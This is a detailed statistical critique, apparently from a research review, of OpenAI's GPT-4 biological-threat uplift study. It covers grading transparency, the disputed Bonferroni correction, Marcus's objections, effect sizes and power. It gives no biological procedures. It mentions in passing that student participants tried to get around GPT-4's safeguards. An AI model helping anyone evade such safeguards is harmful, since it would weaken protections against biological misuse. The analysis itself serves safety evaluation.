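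| What the standard calls for | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| An example task and answer, and whether the example is typical | One task and a few grading criteria, without an answer or any word on whether it is typical |
| Who wrote the rubric, and how they checked its quality | Gryphon's specialists, working from ideal answers, with no mention of an independent review |
| The number of graders and their qualifications | Two experts, with detailed qualifications for one |
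| Whether graders knew the source of an answer, and how they settled disagreements | They did not know the source, and there is nothing on disagreements |
| How closely graders agreed | Nothing |
| Which model did the automated grading, and how well it matched human graders | Nothing |

This level of detail was not unusually low for the field. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three leading models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included an example question, though OpenAI's 2024 study had. The o3 report's description of a set of long-form biorisk questions from OpenAI and Gryphon met only 8 of the 22 applicable criteria, even counting partial credit.

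Security is a good reason to withhold the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from an industry body, would likewise share in-depth evaluation methods only within trusted networks and disclose private datasets only in private. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says developers can keep such material secret and have an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, read it and publish a statement about it, so that readers don't have to take the developer's word for it. OpenAI reports no review of this kind.

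Security doesn't explain the blank entries in the table, though. Publishing how often two graders agreed, or which model checked their work, would reveal no biological information.

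## What the scores showed

Outsiders can't check the grading, but OpenAI published the scores. On average, people with GPT-4 did better than those without it on two of the five measures and about the same on the other three.

| Measure | Experts with GPT-4 | Students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 to 10) | 0.88 points higher | 0.25 points higher |
| Completeness (1 to 10) | 0.82 points higher | 0.41 points higher |
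| Innovation (1 to 10) | No trend, low scores in both groups | No trend, low scores in both groups |
| Time taken | No evidence of time saved | No evidence of time saved |
| Self-rated difficulty (1 to 10) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The gains in accuracy and completeness are averages over the five tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran.

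Gizmodo mistakenly reported the accuracy gains as increases of 8.8% for experts and 2.5% for students. The gains were 0.88 and 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, and a percentage increase depends on what people scored without GPT-4. If the internet-only experts had averaged 5, for example, a gain of 0.88 points would be an increase of about 18%. It would be 8.8% only if they had averaged 10, the maximum score, which would have left no room for a gain.

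The experts gained about as much in accuracy as in completeness, while the students gained more in completeness than in accuracy. We'd expect the students' result if standard GPT-4 mostly gave them extra details to write down, but their two gains differ by only 0.16 points, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

OpenAI scored innovation to see whether GPT-4 helped people find obscure information or combine known information in new ways. It found no sign of either, though people had little reason to try anything new in these tasks.

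Tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes each on average, with or without GPT-4. Chatbots might still speed up such research. OpenAI paid the experts by the hour and gave them more time than nearly all of them needed, so they had little reason to hurry. The students may have lost any time GPT-4 saved them by trying to get around its safeguards, and people with GPT-4 may have used the time they saved to write longer answers.

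### A consistent direction

OpenAI says that GPT-4 raised average accuracy on "almost all" tasks in both cohorts. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who wrote a sharp critique of the study soon after it appeared, quotes an unnamed colleague whose more exact count fits that description. According to the colleague, nine of the ten comparisons (five tasks in each of two cohorts) showed a difference in the same direction.

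If GPT-4 made no difference and the ten comparisons were independent coin tosses, the model group would score higher in nine or more of them only about 1% of the time. Marcus makes a similar argument about the number of experts who scored at least 8 out of 10, which was higher in the model group on all five tasks. He points out that five coins all land tails only once in 32 throws, and concludes that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

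However, coin tosses are independent and these comparisons aren't, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If a few especially good researchers happened to land in the model group, they would have raised its results on every task at once. How much this matters depends on how well a person's score on one task predicts their scores on the others:

| Correlation between a person's scores on any two tasks | How often chance alone puts the model group ahead on all five |
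|---|---|
| 0 (the coin tosses) | 3% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the gaps between the groups' averages follow a normal distribution, so they are only approximate for counts of high scorers. But even a weak correlation raises Marcus's result above the usual 5% limit. A correlation of 0.5 also raises the chance of nine or more out of ten from 1% to about 8%.

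Some correlation between the tasks is likely, since people who are careful and search well should do better on all of them. Anyone with OpenAI's raw data should be able to calculate how strong it was. The consistent direction is still evidence that GPT-4 helped, but it's weaker evidence than it would be if the tasks were independent, like coin tosses. A better test would compare people's total accuracy scores across the five tasks, which gives one number per person instead of treating the tasks as separate experiments. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this comparison would be significant without the correction.

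### Counting the high scorers

An average gain of 0.88 points per task in a group of 25 people could mean that most of them improved by about a point, or that three improved by about seven points each and GPT-4 didn't help the other 22. The second possibility is more worrying, because an attacker whose plan is slightly better but still hopeless is no more dangerous than before.

OpenAI therefore ran a second analysis, counting how many people in each group scored 8 or more for accuracy on each task. In principle, only a 10 meant that someone had completed the task, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were also concerning. This is sensible, although OpenAI gives no particular reason for choosing 8 over 7 and doesn't say whether it chose before seeing the scores. The choice probably made little difference, as a threshold of 7 gave similar results. More experts reached each threshold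 when they had GPT-4, but the increases were not statistically significant.

OpenAI learned almost nothing from thresholds of 9 and 10, because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation. So on the other four tasks, hardly anyone in any group met the study's standard of success.

OpenAI also counted how many of each person's task scores were at or above the threshold. An expert with scores of 8, 5, 9, 7 and 3 would have a count of 2 with a threshold of 8 and a count of 3 with a threshold of 7. OpenAI compared the groups' counts using a t-test, which compares averages, and a Mann-Whitney U-test, which compares how people rank. Neither test showed a statistically significant difference, but OpenAI described the effect sizes for the experts as "moderately large".

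It is surprising that an effect described as "moderately large" was not statistically significant. An effect size of this kind is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' typical spread. With 25 people in each group, any gap larger than about 0.47 standard deviations would be significant in a t-test that looks only for a gain, at the usual 5% limit. Either the gap was smaller than that and "moderately large" was generous, or OpenAI held the counts to a stricter standard. In both cases, "moderately large" is hard to reconcile with the "mild uplift" in the study's summary, and people who read only the summary would not have known about the stronger description.

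Marcus objected to using thresholds at all, because they discard information. With a threshold of 8, the count of people who reach it doesn't change if GPT-4 raises someone's score from 3 to 7, but goes up by one if it raises someone's score from 7 to 8. He also argued that nobody knows how a threshold in the study relates to real-world danger, where a group could work together for much longer and learn from its mistakes. Someone who scored a 6 alone in half an hour might do far better under those conditions.

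Both objections are reasonable, but the second also applies to the averages, and a high score has a clearer meaning than an average does. Under the missed-step rule, someone who scored an 8 can't have left out many of the basic steps. Both analyses are useful because the averages are more sensitive and the counts are closer to the question that matters. The *GPT-4o System Card* reported the results of OpenAI's next trial, which covered the same five stages, as pass rates.

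### One expert against four

The most quoted figures from the study come from the formulation task:

| Experts | Scored 8 or more | Scored below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only group | 1 | 24 |
| Model group | 4 | 21 |

Marcus took these counts from OpenAI's results and wrote that experts with GPT-4 were "four times more likely to succeed" at the task. He was shocked that neither OpenAI nor the press had pointed this out.

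The 16% is four times the 4%, but the groups differ by only three people. The ratio isn't a reliable measure of how much GPT-4 helps, because one grader's decision about one answer could change it greatly. If one more expert in the internet-only group had scored an 8, the ratio would have been two, and if the one who did reach 8 had scored a 7, it would have been infinite.

Five of the 50 experts scored 8 or more, four of them in the model group. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this favorable to the model group. The test assumes that GPT-4 made no difference, so these five would have scored 8 or more in either group, and only random assignment decided which group they were in. In 2.5% of the 2,118,760 ways to pick five people out of 50, all five are in the model group, and in another 14.9%, exactly four are. The p-value is the sum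 of these, about 0.17, or roughly one in six.

OpenAI used a different method, Barnard's exact test, which doesn't treat the total of five high scorers as fixed. It assumes that everyone in both groups has the same chance of scoring 8 or more, and calculates how often a gap at least as large as the real one would appear. Since that chance is unknown, the test tries every value from 0% to 100% and keeps the highest frequency. For small groups, this usually makes it somewhat better than Fisher's test at detecting a real difference. Here it gave a one-sided p-value of about 0.12, still well above 0.05.

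Marcus also chose this task after seeing the results for all the tasks. With ten comparisons and so few high scorers, at least one striking ratio by chance would not be surprising. And "succeed" is too strong, because OpenAI counted only a score of 10 as success.

The difference could still be real. If GPT-4 raised an expert's chance of a high score from 4% to 16%, we'd expect one high scorer against four in groups of this size. With one in the internet-only group, the model group would have needed six for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05, even without correcting for multiple tests. A better response to these figures than alarm or reassurance is Marcus's proposal to repeat the experiment with more experts and a single uncorrected test chosen in advance.

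### How OpenAI interpreted the results

OpenAI wrote in its summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. In the discussion section, it wrote that the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information" about biological threats, with the clearest signs in accuracy and completeness. OpenAI was uncertain whether increases of this size were meaningful in practice.

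The second description is more accurate. The experts' gain of 0.88 points is OpenAI's best estimate, not an upper limit, and with 25 people per group the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. "At most" wrongly implies that the study ruled out anything larger than a mild gain. The summary also leaves out that, according to the discussion, the finding is mainly about experts using a model without safeguards.

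Most later accounts repeat the first description or go further. Walsh wrote that the RAND and OpenAI studies both concluded that a chatbot "did not give users an edge" in planning, which is stronger than anything OpenAI claimed, though he also warned that the findings should not be considered conclusive. More than two years later, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summed up the result as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift". In a table of similar trials, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) adds that the uplift was not significant "after correction". That qualifier matters because the verdict depended on a choice OpenAI made in its analysis.

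OpenAI also found from participants' search histories that detailed instructions, even for quite dangerous agents, were easier to find online than it had expected. Because biological attacks have nonetheless been rare, OpenAI inferred that the bottleneck is more likely to be laboratory access and expertise in fields such as microbiology than information. If so, wider access to technology such as cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could change the risk even if chatbots stopped improving.

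Few people scored a 9 or a 10 on four of the five tasks, which is odd if the information was so easy to find. The missed-step rule may explain part of this, and so may the short time people spent on each answer. But finding a paper is also easier than working out which parts of it matter and combining them into a complete procedure. A chatbot could help with that, so although it's plausible that GPT-4 had nothing to add, that doesn't follow just because the raw material is easy to find.

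## Whether the correction for multiple comparisons was right

OpenAI's statement that none of these gains was statistically significant depends on how strictly it tested them. Because it ran many tests, it used the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance on each one. Marcus argued that the correction was needless and hid a real effect. Statisticians have disagreed about such corrections for decades, so neither side can settle the question by appealing to standard practice.

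### Why more tests call for a stricter limit

If GPT-4 had no effect on anything, a single test at the usual significance threshold would still have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive would rise to about 40% with ten independent tests and 92% with 50. A researcher who ran 50 tests would find two or three "significant" results on average. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives the chance of at least one false positive in *n* such tests at a threshold of α as 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

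The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each one has to reach a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.05. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that this keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05. Suppose a researcher runs *M* tests, and in *M*₀ of them there is no effect. Each of those *M*₀ tests has a 0.05/*M* chance of giving a false positive. The chance that at least one of them does is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is *M*₀ × 0.05/*M*. Since *M*₀ can't be larger than *M*, that sum is at most 0.05. The proof holds even if the tests aren't independent or some of the effects are real.

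Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test with a significance threshold of 0.05 would detect a true gain of half a standard deviation slightly more than half the time. With a threshold of 0.001, it would detect that gain about 8% of the time.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI compared the model groups with the internet-only groups using a one-sided t-test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, which makes 50 tests. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it corrected for, and that number depends on which tests it treated as a "family", meaning a set of tests that share a correction.

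| What the family contains | Tests | Limit for each test | Gap needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Total accuracy in each cohort | 2 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy on each task in each cohort | 10 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| Every measure on every task in each cohort | 50 | 0.001 | 0.92 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 0.95 points would be significant in a single test, but the gain would have to be 1.85 points to be significant if the test were one of 50.

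OpenAI used one-sided tests for a gain, which allow the full 5% for false positives in that direction. The more common two-sided test allows 2.5% for a gain and 2.5% for a loss. OpenAI's choice made it easier for a gain to count as significant, which is reasonable in a study meant to warn of danger, because only a gain would be a cause for concern. But it's odd to be lenient about this and then very strict about the significance threshold, if OpenAI did count all 50 tests. OpenAI also doesn't say which direction it tested for time and difficulty, where help from GPT-4 would lower the numbers.

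OpenAI repeated the analysis with Mann-Whitney U-tests, which are less sensitive to a few extreme scores, and again found nothing significant. This suggests the result doesn't depend on whether the test compares averages or ranks, but it doesn't show whether the corrected significance threshold was appropriate.

### The footnote

OpenAI said the accuracy gains were not significant, but conceded in a footnote that "if we only assessed total accuracy", and so made no adjustment for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The footnote gives no p-value. "This difference" could be either of the two just given in the main text, one for experts and one for students, or the difference for all 100 participants together.

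A person's total accuracy is five times their average accuracy, so testing one is the same as testing the other. Whether a gain is significant then depends on how much people's averages varied within each group.

| Whose accuracy | Average gain | Significant at 5% (one-sided) if the standard deviation is below |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 1.86 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| All participants | about 0.57 | 1.70 |

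The students' gain would be significant only if roughly two-thirds of them had average scores within about half a point of their group's mean. That is very unlikely on a 10-point scale, especially since the missed-step rule spreads the scores out. The experts' gain would be significant with a standard deviation below 1.86, and the pooled sample's gain with one below 1.70. Both are quite plausible, so the footnote probably concerns the experts or the pooled sample.

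A pooled result could come almost entirely from the experts. The Verge, as quoted by Werdmuller, reported that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy. Readers could easily take this to mean that OpenAI had found a significant gain among students, which the footnote doesn't support.

Walsh wrote that the results would have been statistically significant without the correction. This also goes further than the footnote, where OpenAI described a test of total accuracy as well as a different significance threshold. Its main tests looked at one task at a time. Testing total accuracy is more sensitive even at the same threshold, because a person's lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out when added together.

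Suppose that GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on every task, that scores on each task had a standard deviation of 2.5, and that the correlation between a person's scores on any two tasks was 0.3. Each task tested alone would have a p-value of about 0.11, which isn't significant even without a correction. Total accuracy would have a p-value of about 0.03. These assumptions are invented, apart from the 0.88, but they show that removing the correction might not have made any single task significant.

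The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* includes a note, added after its author read about Marcus's critique, that methods like the t-test would show significant results. But OpenAI did use t-tests, and the dispute is about which scores it should have tested and what significance threshold it should have set.

### Marcus's case against the correction

Marcus describes the Bonferroni correction as a guard against "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries a huge number of comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports the one that happens to look interesting. He argues that OpenAI needed only one test, because it had one obvious question, whether using a language model makes people more accurate, before it collected any data. He calls what OpenAI did the opposite of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests to make a weak result look significant.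 He thinks OpenAI probably did it by accident, through inexperience.

Gary Marcus's best argument is his objection to the correction for multiple comparisons. The study's central comparison was accuracy with and without GPT-4, and correcting for 50 tests holds that comparison to a stricter significance threshold because OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the tasks. A statistician friend of Marcus called OpenAI's approach "the wrong test for what we actually care about".

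Marcus also says that the correction makes sense when there are many uncorrelated tests. OpenAI's tests were correlated, because the same people did all the tasks and the same answers produced both the accuracy and the completeness scores. When tests are correlated, false positives tend to occur together, so the chance of getting at least one is lower and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. This is a good reason to use a more precise correction, but not much of a reason to use none, because the effect can be small. With five independent one-sided tests at 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. If the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.5, the chance falls only to about 17%. Keeping it to 5% would then require a threshold of about 0.013 for each test, compared with Bonferroni's 0.010.

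Marcus recommends combining all the accuracy scores and running a simple t-test, which would give a significant result according to OpenAI's footnote. A colleague suggested analysis of covariance, a more sophisticated method that compares groups after adjusting for another characteristic, such as previous experience. The colleague predicted that a weighted sum of the five scores would show a "massively significant" effect, because nine of the ten comparisons were in the same direction.

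That was a prediction, and nobody had run the test. The footnote gives some reason to doubt the word "massively". OpenAI wrote that the average gains were not significant but would have been without the correction. If it applied the same corrected threshold to total accuracy as to everything else, the p-value must have been between that threshold and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.001, the result could be fairly strong, but the p-value could also be 0.04.

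The consistent direction adds less than Marcus claims, because his coin-toss figure of 1 in 32 treats the five tasks as independent. That contradicts his objection to Bonferroni, which is that the tests were correlated. Statisticians sometimes use consistency as a reason not to correct. GraphPad, a company that makes statistics software, gives the example of a heart drug that reduced disease in 25 overlapping subgroups, but each of those effects was statistically significant by itself. Most of the effects in OpenAI's study were in the same direction, but none was significant after the correction.

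Marcus's last complaint was that OpenAI had named neither the test it used nor the p-value it obtained. The current appendix does list the tests, which are one-sided t-tests, Mann-Whitney tests, and Barnard's tests for counts of high scorers. But he is still right that OpenAI gives no p-value for total accuracy, the comparison the dispute depends on.

### The case for correcting

OpenAI could have reported an uplift if GPT-4 had improved accuracy, completeness or innovation, saved time or made the tasks feel easier, in either cohort, on any of five tasks. *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) describes a similar situation in medicine. If regulators will approve a drug for success on any one of five independent outcomes, a useless drug has a 23% chance of approval unless they adjust for the number of outcomes. If the drug has to succeed on all five,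 no adjustment is needed. The right correction for OpenAI's study therefore depends on which results would have led to which decisions, and OpenAI doesn't describe a rule for this.

OpenAI doesn't mention a preregistration, a dated public record of the planned analysis that researchers file before they collect data. The closest thing is the illustrative scorecard it had published the previous month, which listed accuracy, completeness and innovation without ranking them by importance. Marcus is probably right that accuracy was the obvious choice for the main measure. But OpenAI could still have tested whether GPT-4 improves accuracy by comparing average scores for experts, students or everyone, or by comparing the number of people with high scores.

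Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate why the timing of the choice matters with a cancer drug trial that measured ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients can function. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises it to 0.07, which is no longer significant. But if the researchers had declared before the trial that the index was their main interest, even without a good reason, they would have needed no correction for it.

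Total accuracy is in a similar position. If GPT-4 had no effect and OpenAI were free to report whichever of the experts, the students or the pooled sample looked best, the chance of a false positive would be about 11%, not 5%. Nothing suggests OpenAI would have done this, as it reported the less exciting result and put the more exciting one in a footnote. But Marcus proposed his test after reading that it would be significant, so readers can't give it the same weight as a test chosen beforehand.

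Pawitan and Sjölander extend the example to a second team that is interested only in the Karnofsky index and asks for the data on that one variable. It seems reasonable for this team to test it without a correction, so two teams with the same numbers can reach different conclusions. But the correction would seem necessary again if the first team had approached the second because the index looked promising. Marcus is rather like the second team, except that he already knew which result looked promising.

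For drug trials, the US Food and Drug Administration asks researchers to decide in advance whether to correct for multiple comparisons. Under the guidance that Pawitan and Sjölander quote, researchers must either describe their adjustment in the analysis plan or explain why they think none is necessary. OpenAI wasn't testing a drug and had no such obligation, but even a one-page analysis plan would have prevented most of the dispute.

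### The older dispute among statisticians

According to Marcus, a review advises against applying the Bonferroni correction "routinely". This is good advice, but OpenAI may still have had a good reason to apply the correction, and the wider literature is divided.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against correcting in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that routine corrections assume chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thought this was a poor assumption because nature follows regular laws and real relationships are common. He preferred that researchers follow up some leads that turn out to be wrong rather than miss important findings by correcting for every test.

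Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that the correction makes the meaning of a result depend on irrelevant facts about the study. Evidence that a treatment works shouldn't become weaker because the researchers also measured patients' quality of life. Suppose that in OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 did better on the magnification task, with a p-value of 0.003. This would be significant in a family of ten accuracy tests, where the threshold is 0.005, but not in a family of 50, where it is 0.001. The result would lose its significance only because OpenAI had also measured things like time and difficulty.

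Perneger also asked where a family of tests should end, and why researchers who must count every test in a paper shouldn't also count the tests in their other papers, or in their whole careers. Frane replied that choosing a family requires judgment, but so do other research decisions, such as choosing a sample size, and nobody concludes from this that all sample sizes are equally good. A reader of one study usually wants to know about that study, so a sensible family is larger than a single test and smaller than all the tests in a career.

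They disagree most directly about what a corrected test can establish. According to Perneger, the Bonferroni correction applies only to the hypothesis that the groups don't differ on any measure, so a significant result shows that they differ somewhere but not where. Mark Rubin makes a related argument in a more recent paper, summarised in the blog post *Research paper* (2024). He says that researchers who correct their significance thresholds should draw conclusions only about the whole set of hypotheses, and that making claims about individual ones is inconsistent with the correction.

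Frane is right that a researcher can claim that each difference passing the corrected limit is real and still have at most a 5% chance of making any false claim. The proof Pawitan and Sjölander give holds even when some effects are real and others aren't. Rubin's complaint is more useful as a warning that the chance of at least one error among 50 claims may not matter to researchers who intend to make only one of those claims.

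Frane also rejects skipping the correction to avoid missing real effects. Any test would miss fewer effects with a looser significance threshold, and he thinks researchers should recruit more people instead. If they can't, they should describe the trend and wait for a larger study before claiming an effect. OpenAI could realistically have done this, though waiting is harder to accept here than in most research because a missed effect could mean missing a dangerous model.

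Even these opponents of corrections would agree about much of OpenAI's study. Perneger accepts corrections when researchers repeat the same test in many subgroups without having predicted which ones would differ. OpenAI's tests of individual tasks fit this description, as there is no sign that it had predicted which stage GPT-4 would help with most. A claim that GPT-4 helps experts with formulation, based on four high scorers out of 25, therefore needs a correction. Frane doubts that any competent statistician would correct a study's main test to account for descriptive follow-up tests. If OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main test in advance, he would presumably not have corrected it for the other measures.

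OpenAI's correction was appropriate for claims about individual tasks but not for its overall conclusion that "GPT-4 provides at most a mild uplift". That conclusion is about accuracy as a whole, so OpenAI should have tested total accuracy, perhaps with a significance threshold of 0.025 because there were two cohorts. The experts' gain would meet that threshold if the standard deviation of their averages was below about 1.55, but readers can't tell from the footnote whether it was. Without an analysis plan, they can conclude from the footnote at most that the study found moderate evidence of a gain, probably among experts using a model that didn't refuse.

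Perneger also points out that statisticians first developed corrections for multiple comparisons for repeated decisions, such as whether to ship each batch of light bulbs from a factory. A manufacturer who takes 20 samples from every batch and rejects the batch if any one of them fails will throw away too many good batches. Perneger objects to using the same logic to judge the evidence in a single study. But OpenAI hoped to run its test on one model after another and act on the results, which is much more like factory inspection than most biology research is. That is a reason for OpenAI to fix its error rates in advance, though not necessarily at 5% or by Bonferroni's method.

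### Alternatives to Bonferroni

The simplest alternative is to choose one main outcome before the study begins. MPOG (2025), a research network of hospitals, recommends that researchers with several outcomes select a primary one or combine them into a global measure, instead of adjusting p-values. In OpenAI's study, the experts' total accuracy would have served as both the primary outcome and the global measure.

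OpenAI could also have fixed the order of its tests in advance. For example, it could have tested the experts' total accuracy at the 5% level, then the students' total accuracy, then completeness, stopping at the first result that wasn't significant. This would keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even though each test uses the full 5% threshold. The drawback is that a real effect late in the list would go untested if an earlier test failed.

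Holm's method is often a better choice than Bonferroni because it gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer effects. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The divisor then drops by one for each next p-value, until one fails. With ten tests, the limits are 0.05/10, 0.05/9, 0.05/8 and so on. Holm's method wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because its first step uses the same limit as Bonferroni and none of OpenAI's differences passed Bonferroni.

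The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which MPOG suggests when researchers do need to adjust, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It accepts a few false positives in return for finding more real effects. With ten tests, the researcher finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is no higher than *k* × 0.005, and calls the *k* smallest significant. If nine of the ten accuracy tests had p-values just below 0.045, this method would count all nine as significant, while Bonferroni would count none of them. If their p-values were closer to 0.11, as in the invented example above, neither method would find anything significant.

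Researchers can also estimate how many effects are real without identifying which ones. In the cancer trial that Pawitan and Sjölander describe, the three smallest p-values were 0.007, 0.013 and 0.091. If ten tests had no real effects, we'd expect about 0.91 of them to have a p-value of 0.091 or lower. That leaves roughly two real effects among the three, even though none passed the Bonferroni limit. The same calculation for OpenAI's ten accuracy tests would make better use of their consistent direction than treating each result as a coin toss does, though correlation between the tasks would make the estimate less certain.

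A mixed model analyses all the individual scores together while allowing for the fact that each person produced five of them. In its simplest form, it treats every accuracy score as a sum of four parts:

score = average for the task + *β* (if the person had GPT-4) + the person's general ability + random error

The term for general ability accounts for the correlation between tasks, and *β* is the average effect of having GPT-4. Testing this one effect takes only one test, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. If everyone finished all five tasks, the model gives the same estimate and essentially the same p-value as a t-test on total accuracy. Unlike the t-test, the model can handle missing answers, such as those of the two people who ran out of time, and can include previous experience with chatbots. Researchers could also extend it to check whether the effect varied between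 tasks, but with 25 people per group the answer would be very uncertain.

If OpenAI did want to test individual tasks, it could have used the shuffling method behind p-values to correct for multiple comparisons while accounting for correlation. A researcher shuffles the group labels within each cohort, keeping each person's scores together to preserve the correlations between them. The researcher then divides each of the ten gaps in accuracy by its standard error and records the largest result. After ten thousand shuffles, a gap in the original data counts as significant if, divided by its standard error, it is larger than 95% of the recorded values. Anyone with OpenAI's raw scores could do this in a few minutes.

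Recent guidance on uplift trials differs on how strict the significance threshold should be. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend lenient corrections because strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. This is the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, but it would apply even to a single test planned in advance. Under this rule, the dispute about OpenAI's correction might have made no difference, because a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05 for total accuracy would not have counted as significant anyway. The rule is sensible for keeping false discoveries out of journals, but too strict for a study meant to give early warning.

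*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further and argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because nobody currently uses them to make a simple go or no-go decision. It says researchers should concentrate on describing how AI changes what people do. However, OpenAI wanted a tripwire, which needs some rule for deciding when it has gone off.

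Under both sets of advice on significance thresholds, researchers should settle on their analysis in advance and report effect sizes with a range of uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend publishing both the raw and the corrected p-values, so that readers who disagree about the correction can apply their own. OpenAI could have done this by adding a table of the raw p-values, including those for total accuracy in each cohort, and stating the number it divided the significance threshold by.

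## How large the effect was and what the study could detect

Even if it is real, a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 could be trivial or alarming, depending on how much biologists' scores differ anyway and what an extra point would let someone do.

### What a point is worth

How large a gain of 0.88 points is depends on how much the experts' scores varied. It would lift a mid-ranking biologist above almost everyone in the group without GPT-4 if nearly all of that group had averaged between 5 and 6, but above only a few more of them if their averages had ranged from 2 to 9. Researchers account for this spread by dividing the gain by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised effect size.

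The table does this for two standard deviations assumed for illustration. Anyone with OpenAI's raw scores can replace them with the actual value.

| Assumed standard deviation of experts' average accuracy | Standardised effect size | How often a random expert with GPT-4 outscores a random expert without it | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.59 | 66% | 0.03 to 1.73 points |
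| 2 points | 0.44 | 62% | −0.26 to 2.02 points |

If GPT-4 made no difference, the figure in the third column would be 50%. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a rough convention that an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so both effect sizes here are close to medium. The students' gain of 0.25 points would be an effect size of 0.17 or 0.13, both below Cohen's value for a small effect.

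If OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy refers to the experts alone, the effect size for experts must have been above 0.47. A standard deviation of 2 is possible only if the footnote refers to all participants together.

An effect size depends on how spread out the scores are as well as on the size of the gain, so it doesn't measure danger. A careless grader would spread the scores out and shrink the effect size, even if GPT-4 were just as helpful. The effect size also depends on whether a researcher uses scores on single tasks or each person's average. In the invented example in the previous section, scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks. A gain of 0.88 would then be 0.35 standard deviations for a single task but 0.53 for the average of all five.

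Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. They list OpenAI's study at 1.15 but don't show how they calculated that figure. If they used the experts' gain, experts with only internet access would have averaged about 5.9.

A ratio doesn't suit a scale that starts at 1. If Gryphon had graded the same answers from 0 to 9, every score would be a point lower and the ratio would rise to about 1.18, although nobody had done better. Vaccaro and colleagues also give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. On OpenAI's scale, no group that averages more than 2 without AI could reach that ratio, because the top score is 10.

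None of these figures measures how much an extra point would help an attacker. Only a 10 meant that someone had completed the task, so going from 3 to 4 might leave a plan useless, while going from 9 to 10 might supply the one thing it lacked. OpenAI called for research on how large an effect would have to be to matter.

### Which true gains fit the data

Both 95% confidence intervals in the table run from roughly zero to nearly two points. A two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject any true gain within these intervals, so the study is consistent with GPT-4 barely helping experts and also with it helping them twice as much as OpenAI estimated.

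The observed gain of 0.88 points is as far from 1.76 as it is from zero, so whatever the standard deviation, the data fit a true gain of 1.76 points exactly as well as they fit no gain. The lack of statistical significance is therefore not proof that GPT-4 had no effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for researchers who want to claim that a model is safe. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large. In the usual version, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between a limit for gains and a limit for losses.

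If OpenAI had set both limits at one point, the experts' result would have failed with a standard deviation of either 1.5 or 2. The 90% interval would have been 0.17 to 1.59 points in the first case and −0.07 to 1.83 in the second, and both extend above one point. Even if the two groups of experts had tied exactly, the interval with a standard deviation of 2 would have been −0.95 to 0.95, which only just rules out a one-point gain, so the study never had much chance of showing that GPT-4 was harmless.

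The students' result is more reassuring because the upper end of their 90% interval would be 0.96 or 1.20 points. But the result applies only to the version of GPT-4 that could refuse requests.

### What 25 people per group could detect

A researcher can work out a study's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, before recruiting anyone. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect is approximately:

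(*z* for the significance threshold + *z* for the power) × √(2/*n*)

The answer is in standard deviations. The last term, √(2/*n*), is the typical chance error in the difference between two averages. With 25 people per group, this error is 0.283. The *z* values are the number of these errors a result needs.

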